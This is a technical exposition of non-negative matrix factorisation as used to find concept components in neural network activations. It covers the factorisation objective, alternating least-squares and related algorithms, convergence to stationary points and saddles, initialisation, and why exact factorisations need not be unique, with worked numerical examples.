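# Non-negative matrix factorisation of neural network activations: how concept components are found, and why they are neither unique nor easy to compute

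## From activation maps to a non-negative factorisation

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates a table of non-negative numbers by the product of two smaller non-negative tables. Chemists, geoscientists and text-mining researchers used it long before anyone tried it on neural networks. Since 2018, researchers have also used it in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. They record a network's internal activity on a set of images, factorise the record, and check whether the resulting pieces match things a person can name, such as an animal's head or a patch of sky. If a piece matches, they usually call it a concept.

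### What a layer produces

This work began with convolutional networks, which process an image in layers. Each layer applies the same set of detectors, called channels, at every position of the image. A channel's activation map is the grid of numbers it produces, which are large where the channel responded strongly. Stacking the maps of all c channels in a layer gives a block of height h, width w and depth c. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article on ways of displaying what networks compute, describes this block as a cube whose cells are activations.

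Deep in the network the grid is much coarser than the picture, because pooling steps merge neighbouring positions, so each grid position corresponds to a patch of pixels. Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, put the usual number of channels in deep layers at around 256 or 512. That is too many maps per image to read usefully, and looking at one position at a time is no better, since many channels are active there together. But channels often rise and fall together, so we can use a factorisation to look for groups of them and treat each group as one unit.

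NMF needs a table without negative entries, and a common design choice supplies one. Many networks pass each detector's raw output through the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(x, 0): a raw value of 2.4 stays 2.4, and a raw value of −3.1 becomes 0. Whatever a researcher reads off after this step is therefore zero or positive. Many of the values are exactly zero, a property that Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, counted among the attractions of rectifying units. (Some networks have activations with negative values, and for those the method needs changes.)

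### Flattening the maps into a table

For N images of equal size, the activations in one layer form N blocks of h × w × c numbers. Flattening these blocks turns each position in each image into a row containing its c channel values. The result is the activation matrix A, which has n = N·h·w rows and p = c columns. For example, ten images on a 14 by 14 grid with 512 channels give 1,960 rows and 512 columns, or about a million numbers. In other applications, a row may describe an image crop or a text token, but the mathematics is the same.

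The table does not record where each row came from. Collins and colleagues call it a "bag of features", because shuffling the rows changes nothing in the factorisation except the order of the corresponding rows. NMF is not given any information about which patches are neighbours, so if a component covers one connected region of a picture, that coherence must come from the activations themselves.

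### The factorisation

NMF looks for two non-negative tables whose product is close to A:

A ≈ UWᵀ, with U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0.

The usage matrix U has n rows and r columns. The direction matrix W, which some papers call the concept bank, has p rows and r columns. Entry by entry, the model is Aᵢⱼ ≈ Σₖ Uᵢₖ Wⱼₖ, where k runs from 1 to r. The usual measure of closeness is the squared Frobenius error, which is the sum of the squared differences over all the entries:

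‖A − UWᵀ‖²_F = Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − (UWᵀ)ᵢⱼ)².

Each column of W lists p channel strengths, which define a direction in the space of activations. Each row of U corresponds to one image position and gives the amount of each direction needed to rebuild the activations there. A column of W and the matching column of U form a component. The column of U has one number for every position of every image, so it can be reshaped into the original grids to give N heat maps, which show how strongly the component is present across each image.

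The user picks the rank r, the number of components, before the computation and normally makes it far smaller than n or p. With r = 5, the factorisation replaces the million numbers in the example with 12,360. No formula gives the right r. Gillis (2014), in *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, calls the choice "rather tricky" and lists the usual ways to make it: trial and error, the decay of the table's singular values, and expert knowledge of how many components to expect.

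A toy example of the arithmetic has three positions, three channels and two components whose directions are (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3).

| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Usage of component 1 | Usage of component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 2 |

Position 3 is the first direction plus twice the second: (2, 1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1, 3) = (2, 3, 6). Here the product equals A, so the factorisation is exact. With real activations and a small r, some error almost always remains.

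### Why additive parts seemed easier to read

The standard tool for summarising a table like A is principal component analysis (PCA). It also approximates A as a product of two thin tables, but its directions must be perpendicular to one another and its entries can have either sign. The singular value decomposition, a routine computation, gives the best such approximation. No other approximation with r components has a lower squared error, so NMF can at best equal its error at the same r.

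PCA can combine directions that partly cancel each other. Applied to the toy table (without first subtracting the average row), it gives directions of roughly (0.27, 0.42, 0.86) and (0.86, 0.29, −0.41). PCA reconstructs position 1 as 0.96 times the first direction plus 2.02 times the second. Channel 3 is zero at position 1 because the first direction adds 0.83 and the second subtracts 0.83, so the first direction alone would wrongly suggest that channel 3 is active there. Position 2 has a coefficient of −0.94 on the second direction, and it is hard to say what a negative amount of an ear or a wheel would be.

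NMF rules this out, because a sum of non-negative terms is zero only if every term is zero. In an exact factorisation, if a channel is zero at some position, no component in use at that position contains that channel. The exact zeros that ReLU leaves in A therefore lead to zeros in U and W. An approximate factorisation is less strict, since a small positive value in place of a zero adds only a small error, but one component still cannot subtract what another has added.

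The method began with data that could not physically be negative, such as the amount of a substance in a sample. Paatero and Tapper (1994), in *Positive matrix factorization*, presented a new variant of factor analysis that required both factors to be non-negative and weighted each entry's error according to the uncertainty of the measurement. They had environmental data in mind, where measurement errors vary widely. They also observed that ordinary factor analysis often leaves negative entries that no rotation of the solution can remove. Related ideas are older, and some come from 1960s geoscience.

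*Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization* (Lee and Seung, 1999) made the method famous. Lee and Seung compared three ways of building 2,429 face images, each 19 by 19 pixels, from 49 basis images. PCA produced "eigenfaces", some of which look like distorted whole faces. Vector quantisation, which represents each face by a single prototype, also produced whole faces. NMF produced localised pieces, including several versions of mouths, noses and other features in slightly different places or forms. Gillis explains that a few dozen basis images have to rebuild thousands of faces by addition alone, so each should be something that many faces share. Lee and Seung also factorised the word counts of encyclopedia articles, and the word "lead" appeared in one component with "copper" and "steel" and in another with "person" and "rules".

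They cautioned that success with faces does not imply that the method can find parts in any collection of images, and gave objects seen from extremely different viewpoints as a likely failure. Applying the method to activations raises two further problems. First, the components are harder to interpret. In the face experiment, each component is itself a small picture, so a nose is visible in it. A direction in activation space is a list of channel strengths that cannot be viewed this way, so the evidence that it means "ear" has to come from the heat maps in U or from some other way of visualising the direction. Second, the additive model is less well justified. If a pixel in a satellite image covers 30% grass and 70% road, the light recorded there is approximately a weighted sum of the light reflected by each. ReLU guarantees only that the activations are non-negative. Its input is a sum of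 positive and negative contributions, and nothing in the network's design ensures that its output is a sum of non-negative ingredients.

Researchers first favoured NMF for activations mostly because of experience. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reports that NMF groups represent the activations less efficiently than groups found without the non-negativity constraint, but "seem more independent and semantically meaningful". People made that judgement by looking at pictures, which is a reasonable ground for trying the method but a fairly weak one for believing any particular component.

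### Three questions that are easy to merge

If factorising a layer yields a component that is active on dogs' ears, three separate things determine whether we are justified in saying that the network has an ear concept.

In one sense the factorisation is never unique, because rescaling or reordering the components leaves the product unchanged. For example, doubling the direction of component 1 in the toy table and halving its usages gives direction (4, 2, 0) and usages 0.5, 0 and 0.5. This trivial ambiguity matters little, but one cannot compare raw usages between components before fixing a scale. Lee and Seung fixed it by making the entries of each direction sum to one.

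A second factorisation is a problem if it fits equally well but its directions differ in more than order and scale, because it would support a different reading of the same activations. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, treat uniqueness up to order and scale as the main reason NMF results are interpretable, an idea they trace to a 1994 conjecture by Paatero and colleagues. Without uniqueness, they argue, the output may blend the true components. In their example, which extracts five topics from 1,683 news articles, a method with no known uniqueness guarantee spread words about the 1998 White House scandal over several topics, while a method designed to have such a guarantee kept them together. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the example illustrates blending more than it proves that non-uniqueness caused it.

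PCA's best approximation can be computed efficiently, but finding the best one for NMF is NP-hard in general, as Gillis notes. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers are quick to check given the right evidence. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a method that solved every case of it in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size) would make it possible to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. Most experts doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow ranks the question as the biggest open problem in mathematics. He also points out that this kind of hardness could coexist with programs that work well on the cases people care about.

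A researcher with an NMF of a network layer usually has no proof that it is the best factorisation, though it may well be excellent. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a similar situation in a routing problem, finding the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found a route in March 2003, but proving that no shorter one existed took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of computing on a single machine.

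NMF does not test whether the network uses the components it finds. The error it minimises depends only on A, not on the later layers or the network's final prediction. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes this as a choice. Factorising the activations prioritises what the network detected. One would factorise the gradients (the rates at which the output responds to each activation) to prioritise what would change the network's behaviour, or the attributions (estimates of how much each activation contributed to the output) to prioritise what caused the present output. A component can account for much of a layer's activity but have little effect on the later layers, and a faint component can decide the prediction.

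A good result on one of these questions does not settle the others. A factorisation could be unique and provably optimal, yet describe activity that has no effect on the network's output. An experimenter might also remove a component, see the prediction change, and correctly conclude that the direction matters, even though another factorisation with the same error would have divided the same activity differently and passed the same test.

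## Alternating non-negative least squares and what it guarantees

Programs that compute an NMF start from a guess and improve it step by step. Most of them rely on the fact that finding the best U and W together is hard, but finding the best one is easy when the other is fixed. Alternating non-negative least squares (ANLS) solves for U and W in turn until neither step gives any further improvement.

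### Convex in each table, but not in both

A function is convex if, between any two points on its graph, the graph never rises above the straight line joining them. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so a program that keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck in a poor one.

The error is not convex in U and W together, even in the smallest possible NMF. Let A be the single number 1, with one usage u and one direction entry w, so the squared error is (1 − uw)². The pairs (2, ½) and (½, 2) both have zero error. Their midpoint is (1.25, 1.25), whose product is 1.5625 and whose error is about 0.32. A convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. But if w is fixed at ½, the error is (1 − u/2)², which is a convex parabola in u. For tables of any size, the error is likewise convex in U when W is fixed, because every entry of UWᵀ is a linear function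 of the entries of U, and a sum of squares of linear functions is convex.

The components of an NMF have to be adjusted jointly. Finding them one at a time works for the singular value decomposition (SVD), but *Algorithms for Nonnegative Matrix and Tensor Factorizations*, by Kim, He and Park, gives a small table for which it fails. The table's rows are (4, 6, 0), (6, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The best single component puts a 5 in each of the four upper-left cells. Subtracting it leaves errors of +1 and −1 in those cells, and a second non-negative component can correct at most one cell of the table, for a total squared error of 4. Two components chosen together can reproduce the upper-left block exactly and miss only the 1 in the corner, for an error of 1.

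### The procedure

Kim and Park (2011), in *Fast Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, set out ANLS in a form that becomes the following in the notation used here:

1. Choose r and fill W with non-negative starting values.
2. Keep W and find the U ≥ 0 that minimises ‖A − UWᵀ‖²_F.
3. Keep this U and find the W ≥ 0 that minimises the same error.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a stopping rule applies.
5. Scale each direction to length 1 and adjust its usages to compensate.

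Steps 2 and 3 are both non-negative least squares (NNLS) problems, and both split into many small ones. Step 2 has one problem for each row of A, which is to find the r usages u ≥ 0 that minimise ‖a − Wu‖², where a holds the p channel values at one image position. Step 3 has one problem for each channel. In the earlier example of ten images, with r = 5, a round of ANLS consists of 1,960 problems followed by 512 more, each with five unknowns. Step 2 is also useful by itself, because once a researcher has chosen a concept bank W, finding its usages in a new image is a convex problem that a solver can solve exactly.

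A solver recognises the answer to an NNLS problem by the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. Let y = WᵀWu − Wᵀa, which is half the slope of the error with respect to each usage. The conditions are

u ≥ 0, y ≥ 0, and uₖyₖ = 0 for every k.

A component in use must have zero slope, since otherwise using a little more or less of it would reduce the error. The slope may be positive for an unused component, because the only permitted change is to add some of it, which would increase the error. For a convex problem these conditions are also sufficient, so any u that satisfies them minimises the error.

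### Solving one NNLS problem

If we knew which usages were positive in the answer, we could set the others to zero and solve an ordinary least-squares problem for the rest. Lawson and Hanson's active-set method searches for the right division of components into these two groups, typically moving one component at a time. Block principal pivoting, which Kim and Park adapted for NMF, moves several at once. It keeps a group F of components that may have non-zero usage and a group G whose usage is zero. At each step it solves the least-squares problem for F, computes the slopes of the squared error with respect to the usages in G, and moves every component with a negative usage or a negative slope to the other group.

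For example, suppose the directions are (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3), as in the earlier toy table, and the activations at a new position are (6, 1, 0).

- With both components in G, the slopes are −13 and −1. Both are negative, so both components move to F.
- With both in F, least squares gives usages of about 2.63 and −0.16. The second is negative, so component 2 moves back to G.
- With only component 1 in F, its usage is 2.6, and the slope for component 2 is 1.6. All the conditions hold, and the solver stops.

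Swapping all the violating components at once can occasionally lead to an endless cycle, so Kim and Park's solver counts the violations. If several full swaps fail to reduce the count, it swaps only the violating component with the largest index, which is slower but always finishes. The solver never used this fallback in their tests. The proof that the method finishes assumes that no direction in W is a combination of the others. If two directions were identical, for example, any division of usage between them would fit equally well. In *Fast Nonnegative Tensor Factorization with an Active-set-like Method*, Kim and Park remove this difficulty by adding a small penalty on the squared size of the unknowns, which makes the answer unique but slightly changes the problem.

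Their implementation saves time in two other ways. The products WᵀW and AW stay the same throughout a half-step, so the program computes them once. Rows that currently share a group F lead to the same system of equations, so the program does the expensive part of solving it once for all of them. With ten components on a collection of news articles, this sharing avoided 94% of that work in one half-step and 76% in the other. With 160 components on a set of face images, it avoided only 0.5%, because few rows used the same set of components.

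A faster shortcut is to ignore the constraint, solve ordinary least squares, and replace negative values with zero. In the example, this gives usages of 2.63 and 0, with a squared error of 3.205 instead of 3.2. The difference is tiny here, but the result is not the best answer to the half-step, so the argument that the error cannot rise no longer applies. In Kim and Park's tests on face images, the error from this shortcut fluctuated without settling at a small value.

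### When to stop

The KKT conditions also apply to the whole problem. A pair (U, W) is stationary when U satisfies the conditions for the given W and W satisfies them for the given U. Because each half is convex, changing only one of the tables at a stationary point cannot reduce the error.

Lin's *Projected Gradient Methods for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* turns this into a stopping rule. The program takes the slope for every entry of U and W, sets to zero any positive slope whose entry is already zero, and stops when the overall size of the resulting slopes falls below a chosen fraction of its starting value. Lin prefers this to stopping when successive rounds differ very little, because a small change does not show that the program is near a stationary point.

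The rule can give different scores to two versions of the same factorisation, because rescaling a component changes the slopes but not the error. Kim and Park noticed this when a competing method got poor scores despite having some of the lowest errors. Fixing the scale before measuring avoids the problem. Many programs also limit the time or the number of rounds, and a run that ends at such a limit may be far from any stationary point.

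### Multiplicative updates and coordinate descent

Lee and Seung popularised a simpler procedure. It multiplies each entry by a ratio:

Uᵢₖ ← Uᵢₖ · (AW)ᵢₖ / (UWᵀW)ᵢₖ, and then Wⱼₖ ← Wⱼₖ · (AᵀU)ⱼₖ / (WUᵀU)ⱼₖ.

All the quantities are non-negative, so the results are too. The error never rises. Each round takes a number of operations proportional to n·p·r, and the method needs only a few lines of code. But an entry that reaches zero stays there, because any multiple of zero is zero, even if raising it would reduce the error. Lin proved that entries that start positive stay positive, provided that A has no row or column of all zeros. In a network, a channel that never fires on the chosen images produces such a column and causes a division of zero by zero, so it has to be removed first. Even then, an entry can shrink until the computer rounds it to zero.

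Lee and Seung also claimed that their updates converge to a stationary point. Gonzalez and Zhang pointed out in 2005 that a non-increasing error does not imply this.

Coordinate descent, in the form called hierarchical alternating least squares (HALS), updates one column of U or W at a time and uses an exact formula:

Uᵢₖ ← max(0, Uᵢₖ + [(AW)ᵢₖ − (UWᵀW)ᵢₖ] / (WᵀW)ₖₖ).

The formula for W has the same form. Kim and colleagues show that multiplicative updates move each entry in the same direction as HALS, but with step length Uᵢₖ/(UWᵀW)ᵢₖ instead of 1/(WᵀW)ₖₖ. The multiplicative step is never longer than the HALS step, because (UWᵀW)ᵢₖ is the sum of Uᵢₖ(WᵀW)ₖₖ and other non-negative terms. It is short enough to keep every entry non-negative without the cut-off at zero, but this makes progress slower.

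By their count, a HALS round takes 4rnp + (4r² + 6r)(n + p) operations, or about 20 million for the example with 1,960 positions and 512 channels. HALS can fail when a whole column becomes zero, because the denominator in the next update is then zero as well. Programs commonly prevent this by using a tiny positive number, such as 10⁻¹⁶, in place of zero.

The methods differ greatly in speed. In Lin's tests on synthetic tables of 100 by 500 with 20 components, averaged over 30 random starts, multiplicative updates took about 176 seconds to reach an objective of 6,342, while ANLS took about 10 seconds to reach 6,333. But multiplicative updates often make good progress early on. On a set of natural images, they were ahead of ANLS after 25 seconds and slightly behind after 50. When Kim and Park compared seven methods on two text collections and two sets of faces, ANLS with block principal pivoting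 and HALS performed best. HALS was faster on one set of faces and ANLS on the other.

### What the theorem covers

If a program solves each half-step exactly, the error cannot rise, because the old table is always a candidate for the new one. The error also cannot fall below zero, so it must converge to some value. We cannot yet conclude anything from this about U and W, or about whether that value is good.

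Grippo and Sciandrone (2000) prove the stronger result in *On the convergence of the block nonlinear Gauss-Seidel method under convex constraints*. They study a procedure for minimising a smooth function whose variables are divided into blocks, each restricted to its own closed convex set. The procedure minimises over each block in turn. With two blocks, every limit point of the procedure is stationary, even if the function is not convex. (A limit point is a point that the iterates come arbitrarily close to infinitely often.)

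The argument for two blocks is roughly as follows. Suppose the iterates keep returning close to some pair (U, W). The table that the program updated last is the best match for the other, and this remains true at (U, W). If the other table could be improved there, the error would fall in some permitted direction. Near (U, W), a step in this direction would reduce the error by at least some fixed amount, and solving the half-step exactly would reduce it by at least as much. The error would then fall by at least this amount infinitely often, which is impossible because it converges.

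Lin applied the theorem to ANLS. Earlier theorems of this kind required each half-step to have only one best answer, and in NMF it may have many. If W is all zeros, for instance, every U gives the same error. Having many best answers does not matter with two blocks, but it can with three. Grippo and Sciandrone discuss a three-variable function, due to Powell, on which the procedure cycles forever around six edges of a cube without approaching a stationary point. HALS has 2r blocks, so its version of the theorem also requires that no column becomes zero and that every update has a unique minimum.

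The guarantee for ANLS does not limit how many rounds are needed. It also does not ensure that a limit point exists, because the entries have no upper bound, so one table could in principle grow without limit while the other shrinks. Lin ensures that a limit point exists by putting a large upper bound on every entry.

A stationary point may not be the best factorisation, or even a local minimum. A local minimum is a pair with no better pair nearby, even if both tables change. Stationarity rules out only first-order improvements. Papers that use NMF, including those on concept extraction, often call the result a "local minimum", which is a stronger claim than anyone has proved for these procedures. Lin called this a common misunderstanding. Vandaele (2026) writes in *Strong NP-Hardness of Rank-2 Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that standard methods guarantee convergence to stationary points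 at best.

### A run that stops at a saddle

A two-by-two matrix shows the difference. Let A be the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, and let r = 1, so that U and W are single columns u and w. The best fit keeps the 2 and drops the 1, for a squared error of 1. No approximation with one component can do better, even with negative entries, because its squared error is at least the square of the second singular value, which is 1.

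If ANLS starts at w = (0, 1), the first update gives u = (0, 1), because with one component the best u is Aw/‖w‖² whenever this is non-negative. The best w for this u is again (0, 1), so further updates change nothing. The resulting approximation keeps the 1 and drops the 2, with a squared error of 4. All the slopes are exactly zero, so the point is stationary and satisfies the stopping rule.

If we change both columns slightly, to u = w = (ε, 1), the squared error becomes

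(2 − ε²)² + 2ε² = 4 − 2ε² + ε⁴.

This is below 4 for every ε between 0 and √2. With ε = 0.1, for example, it is 3.9801. There are better pairs arbitrarily close to the stationary point, so it is not a local minimum. The error rises in other directions, and changing only w to (ε, 1) gives 4 + ε². The point is a saddle because there are both lower and higher values nearby. ANLS cannot leave it because lowering the error requires changing u and w together, and ANLS changes them one at a time.

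A slightly different start is enough to escape. From w = (ε, 1), the new u is proportional to (2ε, 1) and the new w to (4ε, 1), so each round multiplies the ratio of w's first entry to its second by four. The run from ε = 0.001 goes as follows:

| Rounds completed | First entry of w divided by second | Squared error with the best u |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 3.999997 |
| 1 | 0.004 | 3.999952 |
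| 3 | 0.064 | 3.988 |
| 5 | 1.024 | 2.464 |
| 7 | 16.384 | 1.011 |
| 10 | 1,048.576 | 1.000003 |

The first round reduces the error by less than 0.0001. A program that stopped when the error changed this little would report an error of almost exactly 4, although a few more rounds would have brought it close to 1.

Multiplicative updates can fail on this table from a starting point where ANLS succeeds. Suppose u = (1, 1) and w = (0, 1), and we update w first. ANLS does not use the old w, so it computes w = (1, 0.5) and then converges to the optimum. The multiplicative rule keeps the first entry of w at zero, so the 2 in A remains unexplained and the squared error cannot fall below 4.

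### Where to start

The result depends on the starting values, so choosing them is part of the method. The simplest option is to fill the table with random positive numbers. A random w has essentially no chance of being exactly (0, 1), so it would avoid the trap above, but it can still start close to a saddle and stay near it for many rounds, or end at another kind of poor stationary point. The usual precaution is to run the program from several random starts and keep the factorisation with the lowest error.

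Another option is to compute the starting point from the SVD. The most common version is NNDSVD (non-negative double singular value decomposition), which Boutsidis and Gallopoulos published in 2008. The first pair of singular vectors of a non-negative table can always be chosen non-negative, and NNDSVD scales this pair to form the first component. Later pairs contain both signs. For each of these, NNDSVD splits both vectors into their positive and negative parts and keeps either the two positive parts or the two negative parts with their signs reversed, whichever pair has the larger product of lengths. On the diagonal example, it starts at w proportional to (1, 0), which is already optimal.

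NNDSVD often produces many exact zeros, which multiplicative updates can never change, so some variants fill them with the average of A or with small random numbers. A good start does not guarantee a good result, since Vandaele proved that finding the best factorisation is NP-hard even with two components.

Neither plain NNDSVD nor ANLS involves random choices, so running the two together a hundred times on the same table gives the same components each time, apart from possible rounding differences. This makes the result reproducible, but it isn't evidence that the components are stable, because every run repeats the same calculation. A hundred runs of ANLS started at w = (0, 1) would also agree, each with an error of 4. To test stability, a researcher has to vary the start, let each run converge, and compare the components after allowing for their order and scale.

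### Approaching from outside

The methods described so far keep U and W non-negative at every step. The eNMF method, introduced by Lu, Monsoor and colleagues (2026) in *An Exterior Method for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, starts with tables that violate this constraint. It first uses the SVD to compute the best approximation without the sign constraint, then multiplies both tables by the same r by r rotation matrix R. This changes the individual entries but leaves the product unchanged, since (UR)(WR)ᵀ = URRᵀWᵀ = UWᵀ. eNMF searches for a rotation that minimises the total size of the negative entries.

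If a rotation removes every negative entry, the factorisation is globally optimal, because it has the same error as the SVD. This happened on dense synthetic tables and on a table of spoken digits with 40, 80 or 100 components. If negative entries remain, eNMF raises them to zero or above while adjusting the others to limit the added error, and finishes with HALS.

The 81 baselines are nine existing algorithms, each run from nine starts: five random, NNDSVD and three other constructions. Lu and colleagues compared eNMF with the best of the nine runs for each algorithm. Given equal time on the real data, eNMF had a lower error than the strongest baseline in every case, by up to about 8% on face images, 5 to 7% on a table of verbs and 1 to 5% on spoken digits. When the methods had to reach the same error, eNMF needed roughly 14 to 26% less time than the runner-up.

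The next-best algorithm was usually AO-ADMM, from *A Flexible and Efficient Algorithmic Framework for Constrained Matrix and Tensor Factorization* (Huang, Sidiropoulos and Liavas, 2015). It alternates between U and W as ANLS does, but solves each half-step with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), an iterative technique also used by the concept-extraction method CRAFT. On synthetic data, eNMF was typically five to six times faster than AO-ADMM. On real data, the eNMF paper's introduction gives runtimes up to 500% longer for the next-best algorithm, but its table shows at most about 36% longer. ANLS with block principal pivoting was not among the 81 baselines, but Lu and colleagues tested it separately and found it slower than eNMF on all the real data they tried.

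These are mainly gains in speed. The other algorithms usually reached a similar error when Lu and colleagues let them run long enough, sometimes for days. The paper calls the end points local minima, but it checks only the KKT conditions, which a saddle point can also satisfy.

Lu and colleagues also compared the components themselves. Across more than 400 experiments, they found only four cases in which an algorithm reached a distinct solution. But their definition of "equivalent" allows rotations, which change the directions in W, so two equivalent solutions could suggest different concepts. On the real data they used a stricter test that allowed only reordering and rescaling. Components from different algorithms matched well when the errors were equal, but many stopped matching when one error was slightly higher. None of the tables contained network activations. If activations behave the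 same way, a researcher who stops a run early could have nearly the right error but noticeably different components.

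## Why different factorisations can fit the same activations equally well

Two NMF runs may disagree because one stopped too early. They may also disagree when both have reached the lowest possible error, and then further computing cannot show which one to believe. Whether runs can disagree at the lowest error depends on the activation matrix and on the number of components, r.

### Every alternative comes from a small matrix Q

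Suppose that A = UWᵀ exactly, and that r equals the rank of A, which is the number of linearly independent rows. Take any invertible r by r matrix Q, and write Q⁻ᵀ for the transpose of its inverse. Then

(UQ)(WQ⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = UQQ⁻¹Wᵀ = UWᵀ = A.

So UQ and WQ⁻ᵀ also reproduce A exactly. They form a valid NMF if neither of them has a negative entry.

Every exact factorisation of A = UWᵀ with r components has factors UQ and WQ⁻ᵀ for some invertible Q. Let A = U′W′ᵀ be another such factorisation. Because A has rank r, the columns of U are linearly independent, and so are the columns of U′. Both sets span the column space of A, so U′ = UQ for some invertible Q. Substituting gives UWᵀ = UQW′ᵀ. Since the columns of U are independent, we can cancel U to get Wᵀ = QW′ᵀ, or W′ = WQ⁻ᵀ. Vavasis (2008), in *On the complexity of nonnegative matrix factorization*, uses this fact to restate exact NMF as starting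 from any factorisation of A, ignoring signs, and searching for a Q that removes all the negative entries.

The columns of W and of WQ⁻ᵀ span the same space, so all the exact factorisations place the data in the same r-dimensional part of activation space. They can differ in the r directions chosen inside it, which are what people interpret. If Q only reorders and rescales, the difference is the trivial ambiguity. Any other Q that keeps both tables non-negative gives a different set of candidate concepts. Q has r² entries, and r of them only set the scale, so with five components 20 numbers remain that only the non-negativity constraint restricts. Without that constraint, every invertible Q would give an equally good fit.

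The argument also applies to approximations. An NMF of real activations is an exact factorisation of a nearby table Â = UWᵀ, rather than of A itself. The error depends only on Â, so every exact factorisation of Â has the same error as the one the program found.

### A cone between the data and the axes

Donoho and Stodden (2003) described the problem geometrically in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* Each row of A is a point in a space with one axis per channel. All the points lie in the non-negative orthant, the region where no coordinate is negative (a quarter of the plane when there are two channels). The directions in W generate a cone, the set of all their combinations with non-negative usages. An exact NMF is therefore a cone with r edges that contains every row of A and stays inside the orthant.

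If the rows crowd together in the middle of the orthant, many cones fit around them. A table with two rows and two channels shows this:

A = [[5, 4], [4, 5]].

One exact factorisation has directions (2, 1) and (1, 2), with usages (2, 1) for the first row and (1, 2) for the second. Another has the two axes as its directions and A itself as its usage table. (Here Q = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] leads from one to the other.) In fact any pair of directions (1, s) and (t, 1) works, as long as s and t both lie between 0 and 0.8. With s = t, the reading of the first row changes as follows:

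| s | Directions | Usages in the row (5, 4) | Share of the row's activity due to component 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 5 and 4 | 56% |
| 0.5 | (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) | 4 and 2 | 67% |
| 0.8 | (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1) | 5 and 0 | 100% |

Every factorisation in the range fits the activations with zero error. At one end, the row is a nearly even mixture of two concepts, each confined to a single channel. At the other end, it is a pure example of one concept that involves both channels.

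If A is the diagonal matrix [[5, 0], [0, 5]], there is no such freedom. Its rows lie on the two axes, and the only cone that contains both axes and stays inside the orthant is the orthant itself.

For r = 2, the factorisation is unique exactly when, in both U and W, each column has a positive entry in some row where the other column has a zero (Gillis and Rajkó, 2022, *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*). Among the earlier results surveyed in that paper, r = 2 is the only case with a necessary and sufficient condition.

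### Four crops with two exact answers

The alternatives need not form a continuous range. The next table has four crops and four channels, and exactly two factorisations with three components.

| Crop | Activations in channels 1 to 4 | Usages in factorisation 1 | Usages in factorisation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 2, 4, 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 2 |
| 2 | 4, 2, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 2 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 2, 1, 2, 3 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
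| 4 | 2, 3, 2, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |

| Component | Direction in factorisation 1 | Direction in factorisation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 2, 2) | (2, 0, 0, 2) |
| 2 | (0, 2, 2, 0) | (2, 2, 0, 0) |
| 3 | (2, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 2, 1) |

For crop 3, factorisation 1 gives (0, 0, 2, 2) + (2, 1, 0, 1) = (2, 1, 2, 3), and factorisation 2 gives the same row as (2, 0, 0, 2) + (0, 1, 2, 1). Both factorisations also reproduce the other rows.

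The two factorisations share no direction, even after rescaling. In factorisation 1, crop 2 is a pure example of component 3 and crop 1 is a mixture, whereas in factorisation 2, crop 1 is pure and crop 2 is a mixture. Crops 3 and 4 have the same usages in both, but those usages refer to different directions, so a reader who compared only the usage tables could miss the disagreement.

We can see why there are no other answers by drawing the problem in two dimensions. In every row, channels 1 and 3 add up to 4, and so do channels 2 and 4. We can therefore plot each crop at the point (channel 1 ÷ 4, channel 2 ÷ 4), which always lies in a square with sides of length 1. On each side of the square, one channel is zero. Crop 1 is at the middle of the left side, crop 2 is at the middle of the right side, and crops 3 and 4 are at (½, ¼) and (½, ¾). The directions, suitably rescaled, are also points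 in the square. A three-component factorisation is a triangle that fits inside the square and contains all four crops.

Vavasis designed this arrangement to represent a yes-or-no choice in a proof that exact NMF is hard, and showed that only two triangles fit. Crop 1 lies on the left side of the square, so it is either a corner of the triangle or on an edge along that side. The same is true of crop 2 and the right side. The triangle cannot have edges along both sides, because no triangle has two parallel edges. Crops 1 and 2 cannot both be corners either, because the line between them would be an edge of the triangle, and crops 3 and 4 lie on opposite sides of that line. So one of the two crops is a corner, and the triangle has an edge along the opposite side of the square. If crop 2 is the corner, the triangle can include crops 3 and 4 only if that edge takes up the whole left side, which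 gives factorisation 1. If crop 1 is the corner, the same reasoning gives factorisation 2.

The matrix that converts factorisation 1 into factorisation 2 has rows (½, −½, 1), (−½, ½, 1) and (½, ½, 0). It has negative entries, but its product with U has none. Both factorisations are locally rigid, which means that every exact non-negative factorisation close to one of them is the same factorisation with its components rescaled (Krone and Kubjas, 2019, *Uniqueness of nonnegative matrix factorizations by rigidity theory*). Factorisation 1 therefore cannot be changed gradually into factorisation 2 while remaining exact and non-negative. A researcher who tested either one by making small changes to U and W would find no alternative and might wrongly conclude that it was unique.

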